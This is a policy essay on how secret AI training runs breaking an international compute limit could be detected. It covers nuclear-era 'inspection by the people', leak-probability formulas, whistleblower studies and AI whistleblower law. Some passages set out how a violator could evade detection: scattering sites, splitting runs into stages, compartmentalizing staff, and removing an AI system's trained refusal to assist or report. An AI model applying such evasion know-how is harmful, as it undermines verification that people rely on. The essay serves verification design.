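Cryptocurrency mining machines make their guesses independently and exchange very little data with the outside, so a thousand machines in a thousand basements do as much work as a thousand in one hall. A miner can also abandon one site without affecting the others. Training an AI model across scattered sites requires repeated exchanges between them, enough memory for the model, and more chips to make up for lost efficiency. American miners can operate openly, so they build large mines when size is convenient. The 137 mines that officials have identified have an average capacity of 75 MW. Miners who have to hide can shrink their sites to a few kilowatts much more easily than an AI developer can.

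Scattering also gives investigators more chances. Suppose that each of 300 training sites has a 1% chance of discovery during the run, independently of the others. The chance that investigators find at least one is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

Finding one illegal mine usually reveals nothing about the rest, but one site in a shared training run might have software, network addresses or staff that could lead investigators to the other sites. However, investigators would first have to recognize that the site was part of a larger run, and a hundred AI chips in a commercial building could easily belong to a legitimate business.

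In other respects, secret training would be harder to find than a mine. The miners in Malaysia gave themselves away by stealing power, but a well-funded developer could pay for it. Cambridge could estimate China's mining only because miners have to connect to outside pools to earn money, which a secret training run doesn't need to do. Most importantly, the miners were usually hiding from the authorities and the power company. If a government were breaking an agreement, the power company would be working for that government, and the official who answered the hotline might be too.

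## The arms-control idea of inspection by the people

A hotline for reporting violations is of little use if the government that runs it is the violator. In the 1950s, several arms controllers proposed that citizens report instead to an international body, bypassing their own governments. They were thinking of nuclear weapons, but an agreement on AI training would face most of the same difficulties.

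The physicist Leo Szilard argued for a civilian role in monitoring as early as 1946, as Al-Sayed, Glaser and Mian recount in *Societal Verification of Nuclear Disarmament in the 21st Century* (2023). Lewis Bohn took up the idea in a 1956 memorandum for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, and Seymour Melman, an engineer at Columbia University, arrived at it independently. Inspectors normally look for physical traces, such as factories, chemicals or the tremor from a nuclear test. Bohn and others wanted them also to find out what people knew, as Bansak (2012) explains in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. One name for this was "knowledge detection", and Melman called his version "inspection by the people".

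### One defector among thousands

Melman (1958), in *Inspection for Disarmament*, estimated that a country would need 200 to 400 large missiles to devastate one of the world's larger land areas, and that building them would take 40,000 to 80,000 person-years. The project would involve so many people that a single defector could reveal it. A defector could also make up for gaps in physical inspection. For example, missile guidance systems used electronic parts from ordinary shops, so inspectors could not find a missile builder by counting parts.

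Melman wanted the treaty to oblige citizens to report violations. The inspectors would have radio and television time to explain the agreement and describe suspicious signs, such as the use of certain machines. People would report by post. To check that the post was safe, inspectors would constantly mail themselves test letters from around the country and look for any that were missing or showed signs of tampering. They would also protect informants and help them move abroad.

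Melman saw that many workers might have nothing to report. American factories often made parts for machines whose purpose the workers did not know, and some managers withheld it from them. He also had three teams of civilians plan how to cheat on an arms-control agreement. They concluded that secret production would be very difficult, but one team thought a government could succeed by hiding weapons while the agreement was still coming into force, and Melman agreed. The equivalent for AI is a stock of chips that a government sets aside before anyone starts tracking them. Hiding chips this way probably takes far fewer accomplices than running a secret missile factory.

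### What people told the pollsters

Melman's plan required people to be willing to report, so in March 1958 the sociologist William Evan arranged interviews with 3,629 people in six countries. Interviewers asked whether they favored a worldwide organization to inspect for nuclear weapons and missiles, whether everyone should have a duty to report secret attempts to make them, and whether they would report such an attempt themselves.

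| Country | People asked | Favored inspection | Favored a duty to report | Would report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,610 | 70% | 73% | 80% |
| Britain | 1,000 | 72% | 54% | 50% |
| France | 287 | 85% | 74% | 63% |
| West Germany | 282 | 92% | 86% | 73% |
| India | 250 | 78% | 71% | 63% |
| Japan | 200 | 91% | 80% | 83% |

Evan had expected support to fall with each question, because each asked more of people. It did in Britain, France, West Germany and India, but more Americans said they would report a violation than favored inspection. Their comments suggest a reason. Many said that citizens should obey the law, while opponents of inspection often said that the Russians couldn't be trusted. Evan found a similar pattern among 76 members of the American Legion, a veterans' organization, of whom 53% favored inspection and 59% said they would report a violation.

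These people may not have been thinking of their own government. Portnoy (1971), in the law journal article *Arms Control Procedure*, noticed that the poll asked about "someone" secretly making forbidden weapons. It did not distinguish reporting a criminal gang to the authorities from reporting the authorities to foreigners, which is much harder.

Scientists and engineers seemed the most willing to report, at 84% compared with 69% of everyone else. But the survey included only 51 of them across all six countries. Since 80% of the Americans surveyed said they would report, nationality could explain much of the gap if most of the 51 were American.

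Evan warned that answers to such a novel, hypothetical question might not predict what people would do. Melman thought that the plan would have massive support even if only half of them followed through. But a government would prefer accomplices who were loyal, frightened or unaware of what they were working on, so a national average is a poor guide to how they would behave.

### Asylum and a million dollars

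Other writers proposed ways to protect and encourage informants. *World Peace Through World Law*, Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn's plan for a stronger United Nations, would require anyone who knew of a violation to report it immediately to a UN inspection service. The General Assembly would make rules on rewards and on asylum for informants and their families, and no country could punish them, directly or indirectly. The physicist Joseph Rotblat quotes the relevant article in *Societal Verification* (1993).

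Szilard described his version in a story, *The Voice of the Dolphins* (1961). Informants could walk into an office with their families, make a statement and receive asylum. They would also get $1 million tax-free (more than $10 million today). The accused government would pay this reward and get it back if the information was wrong. Portnoy found it hard to imagine how anyone could deliver the reward, or get the informant out of the country, if the government was hostile.

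Bohn wanted each government to make it a crime to hide a violation from the international body, and to publicize that law. Failing to publicize it would itself be a major violation. This was clever because outsiders can check whether a government is publicizing a law much more easily than whether it is hiding a weapon.

### Portnoy's four conditions

Interest in the idea faded in the 1960s. Bansak attributes this to the worsening Cold War and to reconnaissance satellites, which let governments monitor each other without citizens' help. When Portnoy returned to the idea in 1971, he concluded that it could work only if enough people knew about violations, could recognize them, were willing to report them and had a safe way to do so, and if the body receiving the reports could verify them.

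He expected willingness to be the hardest to establish. A legal duty would not be enough, because people will probably do nothing if their government contradicts the treaty. They would have to believe that the agreement was good for their country and for themselves. Evan's poll gives some hope that they would, but it measured support for a hypothetical agreement, before anyone had to give up a real weapon.

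Bohn had suggested telephone offices that would take anonymous calls as a safe channel, and the Norwegian sociologist Johan Galtung had suggested a radio transmitter in every home. Portnoy preferred Melman's test letters because governments were more likely to accept them. The letters would expose a government that stopped the mail, but they might not expose one that carefully opened letters, copied them and sent them on. Such a government would then know who had written. Melman hoped that special inks, papers and adhesives would reveal tampering.

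The stricter an agreement's limit, the fewer people have to know about a violation. If each side could keep more than 1,000 missiles on land and 500 at sea, neither could gain an advantage without thousands of people knowing. If the limit were zero, a few scientists and politicians could break it with three or four warheads in suitcases. The same applies to limits on compute, where breaking the loosest of the proposed bans takes about a thousand times as many chips as breaking the strictest.

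People who take part may also fail to recognize a violation. Even the V-2, a relatively simple rocket, had more than 80,000 parts, and Portnoy doubted that everyone who made such parts would know what they were for. He suggested advertising the warning signs in technical journals.

To show that an international body could handle a large number of reports, he pointed to the European Commission on Human Rights. It had received over 4,600 applications since 1953, rejected about 95% without asking the accused government for comments, and passed on only about 18 cases. For arms control, he proposed sending each report to a rival government, which would compare it with its own intelligence. If the report still seemed serious, the accused government would have to explain itself and might have to allow an inspection.

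This comparison is encouraging about the number of reports but less so about their content, because a human rights complaint can be rejected from the documents alone, while checking a claim about a secret weapon may require someone to look inside a building. Rival governments might also use such claims as a pretext for spying. Portnoy therefore wanted citizens' reports to start as a supplement to other methods.

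His first candidate was a ban on missiles that carry several warheads. Satellites could photograph a missile but not show how many warheads it had. People monitoring AI have the same problem with the chips inside a data center, and in both cases an insider could supply the missing information.

### Rotblat's right and duty

The end of the Cold War made the idea seem realistic again. Rotblat, who had worked on the first atomic bomb and later helped found the Pugwash movement of scientists for disarmament, took it up in a 1992 article and named it "societal verification". He repeated the argument in his 1993 chapter.

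Rotblat accepted that technical methods could verify deep cuts in nuclear arsenals. For other weapons, he wrote, verification that was 90 to 95% effective was generally acceptable. In a world without nuclear weapons, however, a state that had hidden only a few could blackmail other states, so verification had to be almost perfect. He did not think technology alone could achieve that.

He proposed that the treaty give citizens the right and the duty to report violations, and require every member state to write this into its own law. A physicist who told an international body about a secret weapon would then be obeying national law instead of committing treason. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a precedent for this legal method, since it requires its members to pass criminal laws that bind their own citizens.

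Rotblat also wanted scientists to form watchdog organizations that would keep a register of specialists and note when they changed jobs or stopped publishing. The organizations would also note when a project recruited more young scientists than its stated purpose required. Flyorov had noticed the missing physics articles by chance, whereas these organizations would look for such signs routinely.

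He disagreed with earlier writers on two points. He thought rewards might encourage false reports, and he would have ignored anonymous reports because a cheating government could discredit the whole system by flooding it with hoaxes. Requiring a name would make hoaxes riskier, but it would also deter the informants with the most to fear. A system that had to work under a dictatorship would therefore probably need to accept anonymous reports and spend more effort checking them.

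### The clause that negotiators left out

Disarmament advocates drafted a Model Nuclear Weapons Convention that included citizen reporting, protection for informants and a right of asylum, according to TRANSCEND's *Protecting Whistleblowers*. A better opportunity to adopt such measures came in 2017, when governments negotiated the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons at the United Nations. In *Addressing Verification in the Nuclear Ban Treaty*, Mian, Patton and Glaser (2017) urged the negotiators to deal with how to confirm compliance, and proposed a "Rotblat clause" that would set up societal verification and protect the people who took part.

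The negotiators did not agree to the clause, even though none of their governments had nuclear weapons of its own to hide. This is discouraging but perhaps not decisive, because the treaty left most details of verifying disarmament for later.

### From informants to smartphones

By 2012 the emphasis had moved to technology. That year Rose Gottemoeller, the acting US under secretary of state for arms control, suggested that phones and tablets might help to detect an illegal nuclear test. Their motion sensors register small shakes, and if many devices in one region shook at the same moment, analysts could locate the event. She also imagined a government inviting its own citizens to help prove that it was complying.

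One of her examples was a 2009 contest in which the American military research agency DARPA placed ten red balloons around the United States. A team from MIT located them all in under nine hours by rewarding people who found a balloon or recruited someone who did. But the balloons were in plain view and everyone knew what to look for, neither of which is true of a secret data center.

*Redefining Societal Verification* (2014), from the American nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), went further in changing the idea. It describes a process in which governments or international organizations use information from individuals and outside experts. Analysts would study what people already publish, such as photographs, social media posts and commercial satellite images, and might sometimes ask the public for more. The process would not depend on citizens becoming whistleblowers or "amateur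 spies".

NTI's version is easier for governments to accept, but it gives up what made Rotblat's proposal powerful, which was that citizens would expose their own government. In NTI's version, governments draw on public information, often about other countries, and still decide for themselves who has broken the agreement. NTI also argues that legal protection would have to exclude people who disclose classified information, because governments would never accept it otherwise. That may be true, but a government could then classify its violation and remove protection from nearly everyone who knew about it.

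### Loyalty, fear and control of information

Many people would see reporting as a betrayal of their country. Rotblat answered that loyalties have always expanded, from family to community to nation, and that the threat of nuclear war called for loyalty to mankind. Portnoy replied more modestly that people can report out of patriotism if they think the agreement protects their country, and this argument seems more practical.

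That belief may be weakest where it is most needed. In Ibrahim, Rajagopalan and Ibrahim's *The potential and pitfalls of societal verification*, a discussion between contributors from Egypt, India and Malaysia, Rajagopalan points out that many people in developing countries see arms control as a tool of Western domination. Chinese engineers who have worked under American chip controls since 2022 could easily see a limit on AI training the same way. The Malaysian contributor suggests appealing to professional interests instead, since companies that supply sensitive goods want to protect their reputations and avoid penalties. Rajagopalan replies that many small Indian companies ignore the existing rules.

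Fear of punishment is a more direct obstacle. Russia's 2012 treason law covers help to international organizations that act against the country's security, and China's definition of state secrets includes matters of science and technology. Rajagopalan thinks it may be irresponsible to encourage people in some countries to take part. Rotblat expected a treaty to improve these people's chances, because a dictatorship that joined would have to accept monitoring offices on its territory, and investigators would need only a few genuine reports. A dictatorship that refused to join would face sanctions.

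Some writers were more optimistic about closed societies. Portnoy cites arguments that Soviet rule would produce more informants than Western democracy, presumably because more people had reason to resent it. When a scientist asked the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev in 1960 whether he would accept inspection by the people, he replied, "I am ready to undersign such a proposal at any time," but nobody tested the promise. Melman had concluded in 1958 that inspection in the Soviet Union would have to rely almost entirely on the inspectors unless conditions there changed.

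A state can also control what outsiders see by censoring posts, planting false ones and camouflaging buildings. Outsiders also make mistakes when nobody is deceiving them. NTI cites a study that used Chinese social media to conclude that China might have as many as 3,000 nuclear weapons as a warning about analysts who don't know the country. NTI recommends asking Chinese experts to check such findings, which is sensible, though those experts may not be free to contradict their government.

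### Who watches whom

Citizens do not have equal means to investigate. Al-Sayed, Glaser and Mian note that the money and skills for open-source work are mostly in the United States and, to a lesser extent, Western Europe, so analysts tend to study countries that already worry Western governments. Free images from countries such as Brazil and more training elsewhere could help. AI monitoring has started out less one-sided, since Epoch AI's data center database began with American sites and Americans exposed xAI's unpermitted turbines.

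A duty to report could also lead citizens to spy on each other. Portnoy expected cooperation because of the Soviet tradition of public participation in law enforcement, with its comrades' courts and volunteer patrols, but that tradition is at least as good a reason for caution. Even Rotblat's register would track the careers of people who had done nothing wrong, although he believed that scientists could keep it without appearing to spy on their colleagues. For AI, the danger grows as the limit on training gets lower. If only a giant data center could break the limit, it would concern just a few companies and their suppliers, but if 100 chips were enough, people would have a reason to suspect any office with a server room.

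In *Revisiting Societal Verification for Nuclear Non-proliferation and Arms Control*, Al-Sayed (2022) rejects the idea that more transparency will almost surely bring security, and argues that states have co-opted much of today's monitoring to serve Western interests. With Glaser and Mian, she describes a cycle in which governments name a foreign program as a concern, analysts buy images of it, the media report their findings, and politicians demand an investigation. Each round strengthens the belief that anything hidden is a threat, and disclosure may even encourage an arms race.

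This criticism applies to AI. An estimate that China's largest sites have a fraction of the computing power of American ones may reassure people in Washington but lead people in Beijing to build faster. Public information is more likely to reduce danger if there is a binding limit on AI training to compare it with and someone able to act on violations.

### The conditions applied to AI

If governments did agree on a limit, Portnoy's conditions would hold much better in some countries than in others.

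| Condition | Open society | Closed society |
|---|---|---|
| People willing to report | Likely, if staff support the limit | Some, at great personal risk |
| A safe way to report | Largely available | Unreliable, since the state controls networks and borders |
| People who know and understand | Likely for very large projects, doubtful for small ones | Doubtful for small projects, and secrecy is tighter |
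| A body able to check | Possible with access to sites and records | Possible only if the state admits inspectors |

Workers may not know about a secret training run, whether it uses an existing data center or a new one. Melman could count on tens of thousands of workers because a government had to build missiles from scratch. A company that already has a data center can start an undeclared run without building anything, and its electricians and guards will see nothing unusual. A new site brings in builders and suppliers, but they may think they are working on an ordinary data center.

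The biggest difference is how safely people can report. An engineer in California can contact a journalist or a foreign organization within minutes, and a government that tried to stop every such message would attract attention. An engineer on a secret state project in China would have to assume that the authorities were watching, and might have no way to leave the country. Encryption can hide a message's contents, but investigators can still question the few people who knew the secret.

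An agreement between the United States and China would therefore probably produce more reports of American violations than Chinese ones, even if both sides cheated equally. Portnoy expected the same imbalance with the Soviet Union. His plan relied mainly on the openness of American society for assurance about the United States, and on a ban on missile tests, which other countries could monitor from outside, for assurance about the Soviet Union. A similar arrangement for AI would rely on insiders and journalists in the United States, and much more on chip tracking and inspectors in China.

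## Who inside would know, and how likely someone is to speak

Portnoy's first condition was that enough people know about a violation. The staff lists of published models give a rough idea of how many people would know about a secret training run.

### The people a secret run needs

AI companies often name the people who worked on a model in its technical report. Baker and colleagues counted those names for three well-known models.

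| Model | Core contributors | All contributors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 85 | 287 |
| Llama 3 (Meta) | 222 | 529 |
| Gemini (Google DeepMind) | 712 | 1,254 |

The companies define a contributor differently, and OpenAI's figures leave out the Microsoft staff who helped with the infrastructure. A secret project could probably need fewer people, since it would not have to prepare a public product. A few hundred people seems a fair estimate for a frontier model, and perhaps a hundred for a copy of an existing one.

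The next table adds the other groups that a new site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips would involve. Only the first row is based on a count of real people. The other numbers are guesses.

| Group | Number | What they would notice | What they might not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers and engineers | 100–1,000 | The model, its data, the number of chips | Whether anyone declared the run |
| Staff who run the chips | 20–200 | How many chips each job used, and for how long | What the job was for |
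| Builders and electricians | Hundreds to thousands | Heavy power lines, cooling, racks of servers | Who will use them, and for what |
| Chip and equipment suppliers | 10–100 | Size of the order, delivery address | What happens after delivery |
| Utility staff | 5–50 | A large, steady load | Whether it comes from AI |
| Finance, purchasing and legal staff | 10–100 | Costs, contracts, shell companies | The size of the run |
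| Executives and officials | 5–50 | The plan itself | Very little |

An undeclared run in a known data center needs no builders or new suppliers, so the number of insiders falls from thousands to hundreds. Baker and colleagues also include the engineers on a permitted project that managers have altered to hide the forbidden one.

Investors are more likely to know about a secret project as it grows. Ten thousand H100s cost about $340 million at their 2022 price, which a large AI company could pay from its ordinary budget. A hundred thousand cost $3.4 billion, which most companies would have to explain to investors. A government would not need investors. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, an essay on whether an AI company could hide a period of very fast progress, lists the constant need for capital as one reason AI companies now work in public. It adds that a company could sell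 weaker models to help pay for a secret one.

Scattering a training run across many sites would leave a small core of people who understand it and a large number who have each seen one unusual room. Parshall calculates that a developer could complete 10²⁶ FLOP in two years at about 130 sites with 16 H100s each, every one hidden behind the electricity meter of a larger business. That is far fewer than the 3,000 sites estimated earlier, because he allows more time, assumes 8-bit precision and expects scattering to waste much less computing. Each site would need about one repair a year, so one or two full-time technicians could look after all of them. But the developer would also need about 130 willing hosts, and electricians, internet providers and caretakers might notice an unusual installation.

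### Seeing something odd and knowing what it is

Compartmentalization means telling people only what their own task requires. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, pioneered or refined much of this practice. It still led to more than 1,500 leak investigations, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"*.

How much an insider has to know to recognize a violation depends on the rule. Under a ban, an engineer who knows how many chips a run uses and for how many days can work out that it is illegal. Under a duty to declare, the engineer would also have to know that the company had not declared the run, which is usually a matter for its lawyers. Managers can also hide a run's size by splitting it into stages with different names and teams, so that each stage looks like a permitted experiment.

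A public register of declared runs would let any engineer check their employer's declarations. Companies would probably object that it helped their competitors, so Baker and colleagues suggest a private version, in which employees read the relevant parts of those declarations under supervision. An operator who knew that 10,000 chips had been busy all spring could then spot a declaration that they had been idle, even if the operator had never suspected a violation. Baker and colleagues concede that a developer with loyal staff and strict enough limits on what each employee knows might defeat this too.

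If an agreement put monitoring devices on the chips, a violator would need specialists to deceive those devices, and those specialists could hardly avoid knowing what they were doing. One academic interviewed by Baker and colleagues estimated that the United States has 100 to 200 hardware security researchers, including graduate students, and said that the few groups that are very good at attacking hardware know each other.

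### A formula for leaks

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to calculate how long a group can keep a secret. He wanted to show that hoaxes such as a faked moon landing would have come out long ago. Suppose that N people know a secret and that each has a chance p of exposing it in any one year. His formula for the chance of exposure within t years is

L = 1 − exp(−t × (1 − (1 − p)^N))

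The term (1 − p)^N is the chance that all N people keep the secret for a year, so 1 − (1 − p)^N is the chance that at least one of them leaks it. Grimes uses this second value as the average number of leaks per year, and the exponential converts it into the chance of a leak within t years.

Grimes estimated p from three secrets that insiders exposed. Edward Snowden revealed PRISM, a mass surveillance program of the US National Security Agency (NSA). Peter Buxtun revealed the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service left Black men with syphilis untreated. Frederic Whitehurst revealed bad science in the FBI's forensic laboratory. Grimes assumed that each secret had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did, and solved for p.

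| Secret | People (N) | Years | Lowest p per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 in a million |
| Tuskegee | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 in a million |
| FBI laboratory | 500 | 6 | 245 in a million |

His arithmetic is right, given these inputs. The next table applies the formula to a secret that must last three years, using his lowest p and a p one hundred times higher.

| People who know | p = 4.09 in a million | p = 409 in a million |
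|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% | 11% |
| 1,000 | 1.2% | 63% |
| 10,000 | 11% | 95% |

A thousand people would almost certainly keep the secret at the lower p but would probably fail at the higher one, so the formula is of little use without a good estimate of p.

The formula also has a flaw at the high end. Because Grimes uses a probability as the number of leaks per year, that number can never exceed one, and the chance of exposure within three years can never exceed 95%, even if a million people know. A more consistent version is

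L = 1 − (1 − p)^(N × t)

This barely changes the results for the lower p, but it raises the 63% to 71% and the 95% to almost 100%. Grimes fixed a different error in a *Correction* (2016). When the number of people changes over time, the calculation has to add up the risk year by year. That would apply to a data center whose builders leave before training starts.

Grimes's main conclusion was that conspiracies of a thousand or more people soon become untenable, but the moon-landing hoax he modeled would have had to involve 411,000 people and last for decades. A training run can involve 300 people and last for months. A 293-day run with 300 people would have a 90% chance of exposure only if each person had about a 1% chance per year of exposing it. That is 39 times the FBI figure and more than 2,000 times the NSA one. If the run took only 29 days, even the higher p in the table would give about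 a 1% chance of exposure.

### Why p is so uncertain

Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, objects that Grimes studied only secrets that came out. Nobody can count the secrets that were kept, so p may be much too high. But Grimes also counted each institution's whole staff as knowing the secret, and Hagen points out that an institution's size is a poor guide to how many people know its secrets. If only 300 of the NSA's 30,000 staff had understood PRISM, the same calculation would give a p a hundred times higher, as in the second column of the table above.

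These errors work in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is larger. Grimes accepts that his sample may be biased but thinks his other assumptions were so cautious that the true p is usually higher. He may be right. At the least, calculating p from the NSA's entire staff and then applying it only to the people who understand a training run underestimates the chance of a leak.

Grimes also assumes that one leak is enough to expose a secret, but the history of PRISM suggests otherwise. Hagen recalls that Mark Klein, a technician at AT&T, alleged in 2006 that the phone company was giving the NSA access to vast amounts of data. The NSA employees Thomas Drake and Bill Binney also came forward, but most people paid attention only in 2013, when Snowden produced documents. Buxtun, too, tried several times before anyone listened. Grimes's formula is therefore better read as estimating the chance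 that somebody speaks, which may be higher than the chance that the public finds out.

*Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* restates Grimes's assumption that people leak independently of each other. Colleagues rarely do, because they share managers, beliefs and fears, and one person's protest can encourage the others or get them all watched more closely. Suppose that p, the yearly chance that an insider leaks, averages 400 in a million across many projects with a thousand insiders each. If everyone acts independently, the chance of a leak within three years is 70%. If half the projects have completely loyal staff and the other half have twice the average p, the overall chance is only 45%, and a violator would try to make its project one of the loyal ones.

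The value of p also changes with people's circumstances and views. *Suspicious conspiracy theories* describes the philosopher Charles Pigden's idea that a conspiracy is "defectible" if its members would lose little and gain a lot by leaving. A threat of prison lowers p, while an offer of asylum or money raises it, as does a change of heart about the project.

One of Hagen's points makes leaks look more likely. He cites the philosopher M Dentith, who noticed that none of the three people who exposed these secrets was a conspirator; they worked for the institutions and found out. In an AI company, someone on a neighboring team might wonder where 10,000 chips had gone or why six colleagues had stopped talking about their work. A secret project inside a large company therefore has potential witnesses beyond its own staff, though a project at a separate site would have fewer.

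### What employees do when they see wrongdoing

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines how people come to speak, using 30 cases drawn at random from lists of notable whistleblowers. The cases cover 1978 to 2020 and 15 industries. At least 90% of the whistleblowers were insiders, and about 80% of these were mid-level employees or executives. At least 90% of all the whistleblowers knew the general scope and nature of the wrongdoing. This fits the problem of compartmentalization, since people who have seen only one odd detail seldom become well-known whistleblowers.

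At least two thirds made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing. Half of them went first to someone inside the organization. Over 80% of the last reports went to outsiders, which suggests that many people went outside only after their employer had failed to act. Reporting internally first would make a secret training run harder to detect, because an engineer who raises a concern with a manager warns the violator and uses up time without informing an inspector. Where the wrongdoing was ongoing and had a known end date, it lasted a median of three years, much longer than most of the training runs considered here.

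Beri and Baker's sample cannot show how often employees who see wrongdoing report it, because it contains only people who did so successfully. They acknowledge this, and say that cases in which everyone stayed silent often never become public. The three scandals that Grimes used suggest that reporting may be rare. The Tuskegee researchers published their results in medical journals for decades, yet few people are known to have objected. A later review found that at least 26 of the FBI's 28 hair analysts had given misleading testimony, but Whitehurst, who exposed the laboratory, was not involved. In Evan's poll, 80% of Americans said that they would report a secret weapons project. Saying so to an interviewer carries no risk, whereas employers retaliated against 57–67% of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample.

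### Would AI researchers be different?

There are good reasons to expect AI researchers to speak more often. Many believe that the technology could cause a catastrophe, and at least 87% of the whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied seemed to have a moral motive. Some researchers have already spoken publicly. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites a 2024 open letter in which current and former employees of frontier companies demanded a "right to warn" about advanced AI. Skilled researchers can also change employers easily, so they fear losing a job less than most people do. When they move, they still have a good idea of what their old company was training.

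Signing a letter with colleagues is much safer than revealing a particular secret alone. Many AI researchers own shares in their company, and exposing a violation could wipe out much of their wealth. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) makes a similar point, that a company's rising value can act as a collective reward and lead employees to censor themselves. Confidentiality agreements add to the pressure to stay silent. Some researchers will also believe their country has to win the AI race and see a secret training run as a duty.

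Managers also choose who joins a secret project, so opinion among AI researchers in general is a poor guide to whether its members would report it. Scher guesses that a criminal ban would cut effort on frontier research to 1–10% of its earlier level. The people who left would probably include most of those inclined to report, and those who stayed would already have accepted that they were breaking the law.

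How these reasons balance depends on who runs the project. The table below shows the chance that someone exposes a 293-day run, calculated with the consistent version of the formula. The values of p are guesses.

| Project | People who understand it | Yearly p | Chance of exposure during the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary project at an open company | 500 | 1 in 100 | 98% |
| Company project hidden from most staff | 50 | 1 in 1,000 | 4% |
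| State program under secrecy law | 500 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.4% |

At an open company, staff talk about their work with friends, recruiters and former colleagues, and nobody has told them that the training run's existence is secret. A company that wanted to break a rule would have to change those habits, and the change might attract attention. If the company succeeded, only a few dozen people might understand the project, and each would know they would be one of very few suspects if someone leaked.

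A state can add prison, surveillance and security checks. Even if p in a state program were ten times higher than in the table, the chance would be only about 4%. Secrecy can also make it harder for a government to recruit researchers. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* explains that standard background checks can take months or years, and that by some measures nearly half of the top AI researchers originally come from China. An American program might be unable to clear many of them, and would then have to do without their skills or accept people it trusted less.

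Scher and Thiergart judge whistleblower programs and interviews likely to be effective, partly because of their strong precedents, while Baker and colleagues call their effectiveness unclear. Scher and Thiergart's view seems right for a company that has not prepared for secrecy, but the evidence better supports Baker and colleagues' caution for a state program or a small company project with carefully chosen staff.

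### When AI does the work

All these estimates assume that people do the work. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* argues that a very small team of scientists could direct thousands of AI workers. A company can record everything AI workers do and erase their memories, and they can't tell friends outside the company. The company could move its other researchers to harmless projects to avoid a suspicious wave of departures, and use AI to monitor their computers and predict who might talk. The author still considers such a secret burst of progress somewhat unlikely. But if the hidden company project in the table needed ten people instead of fifty, the chance of exposure during the run would fall from 4% to 0.8%.

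Baker and colleagues expect that even if AI can do all the engineering, people will still have to lead the organization and build and maintain the data center. The leaders know everything and have the most to lose, while the builders and technicians may have no idea what the chips are for. Automation would remove many of the mid-level staff who understand the work but did not decide to do it.

AI systems that do engineering work might also become informants. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could require developers to train these systems to refuse to help with violations and to try to report them. A violator could remove this behavior or leave it out of training, but someone would have to do so deliberately, and that person could report it.

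## Legal channels, protection and rewards for AI insiders

An engineer who wants to report a secret training run needs to find someone who can act on the report. The manager with the power to stop the run may have ordered it, and a journalist can publish the story but can't enter the data center. The law usually protects engineers only when they report certain kinds of wrongdoing to certain people, and a secret training run may not qualify.

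### Where a report can go

Beri and Baker found that many whistleblowers report internally first. California now requires the largest AI developers to offer an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who reported, and pass reports to officers and directors every quarter. A training run that takes 29 days could be over before the directors hear of it. Anonymity also gives little protection if only fifty people know about the run.

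A regulator can demand records of a training run only if a law gives it authority over the run. The United States has no general federal requirement to report large training runs, so an official who received a tip might have no power to investigate it. An employee's legal protection can also depend on whom they tell first. The Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that the Dodd-Frank Act, a major American law on financial whistleblowers, protects only those who have reported to the securities regulator, so someone fired after complaining only within the company can't use it.

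Some companies let outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, test their AI models. METR's staff would understand a report about a training run better than most officials would, but evaluators depend on the companies for access and can't order them to stop anything.

Reporters can act quickly and need no legal mandate. However, they usually want documents, and copying them often identifies the source. The law also protects people less when they go to the press. Under the European Union's whistleblower directive, an employee who goes public is normally protected only after an authority has failed to act for three months, or six in some cases, unless there is an imminent danger or a risk of retaliation.

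No international body has a mandate to receive reports about AI training, and taking a report abroad is legally dangerous. American law lets people reveal a trade secret in confidence to a lawyer or a federal, state or local official to report a suspected violation of law, but the provision does not mention foreign or international officials. Stealing a trade secret to benefit a foreign government can bring up to 15 years in prison.

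### What the law protects

Suppose a company trains a model with 10²⁶ FLOP in secret, uses it only internally and breaks no existing law. The table shows whether an employee who reported the run would have protection in December 2026.

| Place | Main law and status | Protection for reporting a lawful secret run |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | AI Act and whistleblower directive, linked since August 2026 | Unlikely, unless the run defeats the purpose of an EU rule |
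| California | SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Only for safety staff who reasonably fear a catastrophe |
| New York | RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027; general whistleblower law already in force | Possible, if the employee reasonably sees a specific danger to the public |
| United States, federal | Bills and drafts | None specific to AI; possible under the proposals |
| China | No known law for AI insiders | None that an employee could rely on |

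The 2019 European directive requires companies with at least 50 workers to have a reporting channel, and it covers current and former employees, contractors and suppliers' staff. An employer that punishes someone who has reported must prove that it had another reason. In November 2025 the European Commission's AI Office opened an online tool that accepts anonymous reports in any official EU language and lets officials ask follow-up questions. The AI Act's timetable extended the directive's protection to reports of breaches of the Act only from August 2, 2026, so the tool existed for its first eight months without that explicit protection.

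A company that sells models in Europe breaks the EU AI Act if it fails to notify the Commission of a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, so an employee who reports this has a strong case. The EU Whistleblower Directive also covers acts that defeat the purpose of a rule, which might include recording one training run as several to stay below the threshold. The case is harder to make if the model never leaves the company, and the Act does not apply to models made exclusively for military or national security purposes. European protection would also do little for an engineer fired by an American company in San Francisco.

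California's SB 53 protects employees who report a violation of the act or a catastrophic danger. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) criticizes the standard for catastrophic danger as too strict, because the danger must involve more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. A bigger problem for detecting secret training runs is that the act protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of serious safety incidents. A technician who sees 10,000 chips running an unexplained job probably isn't covered. California's general whistleblower law protects other employees, but only if they reasonably believe the company has broken a law.

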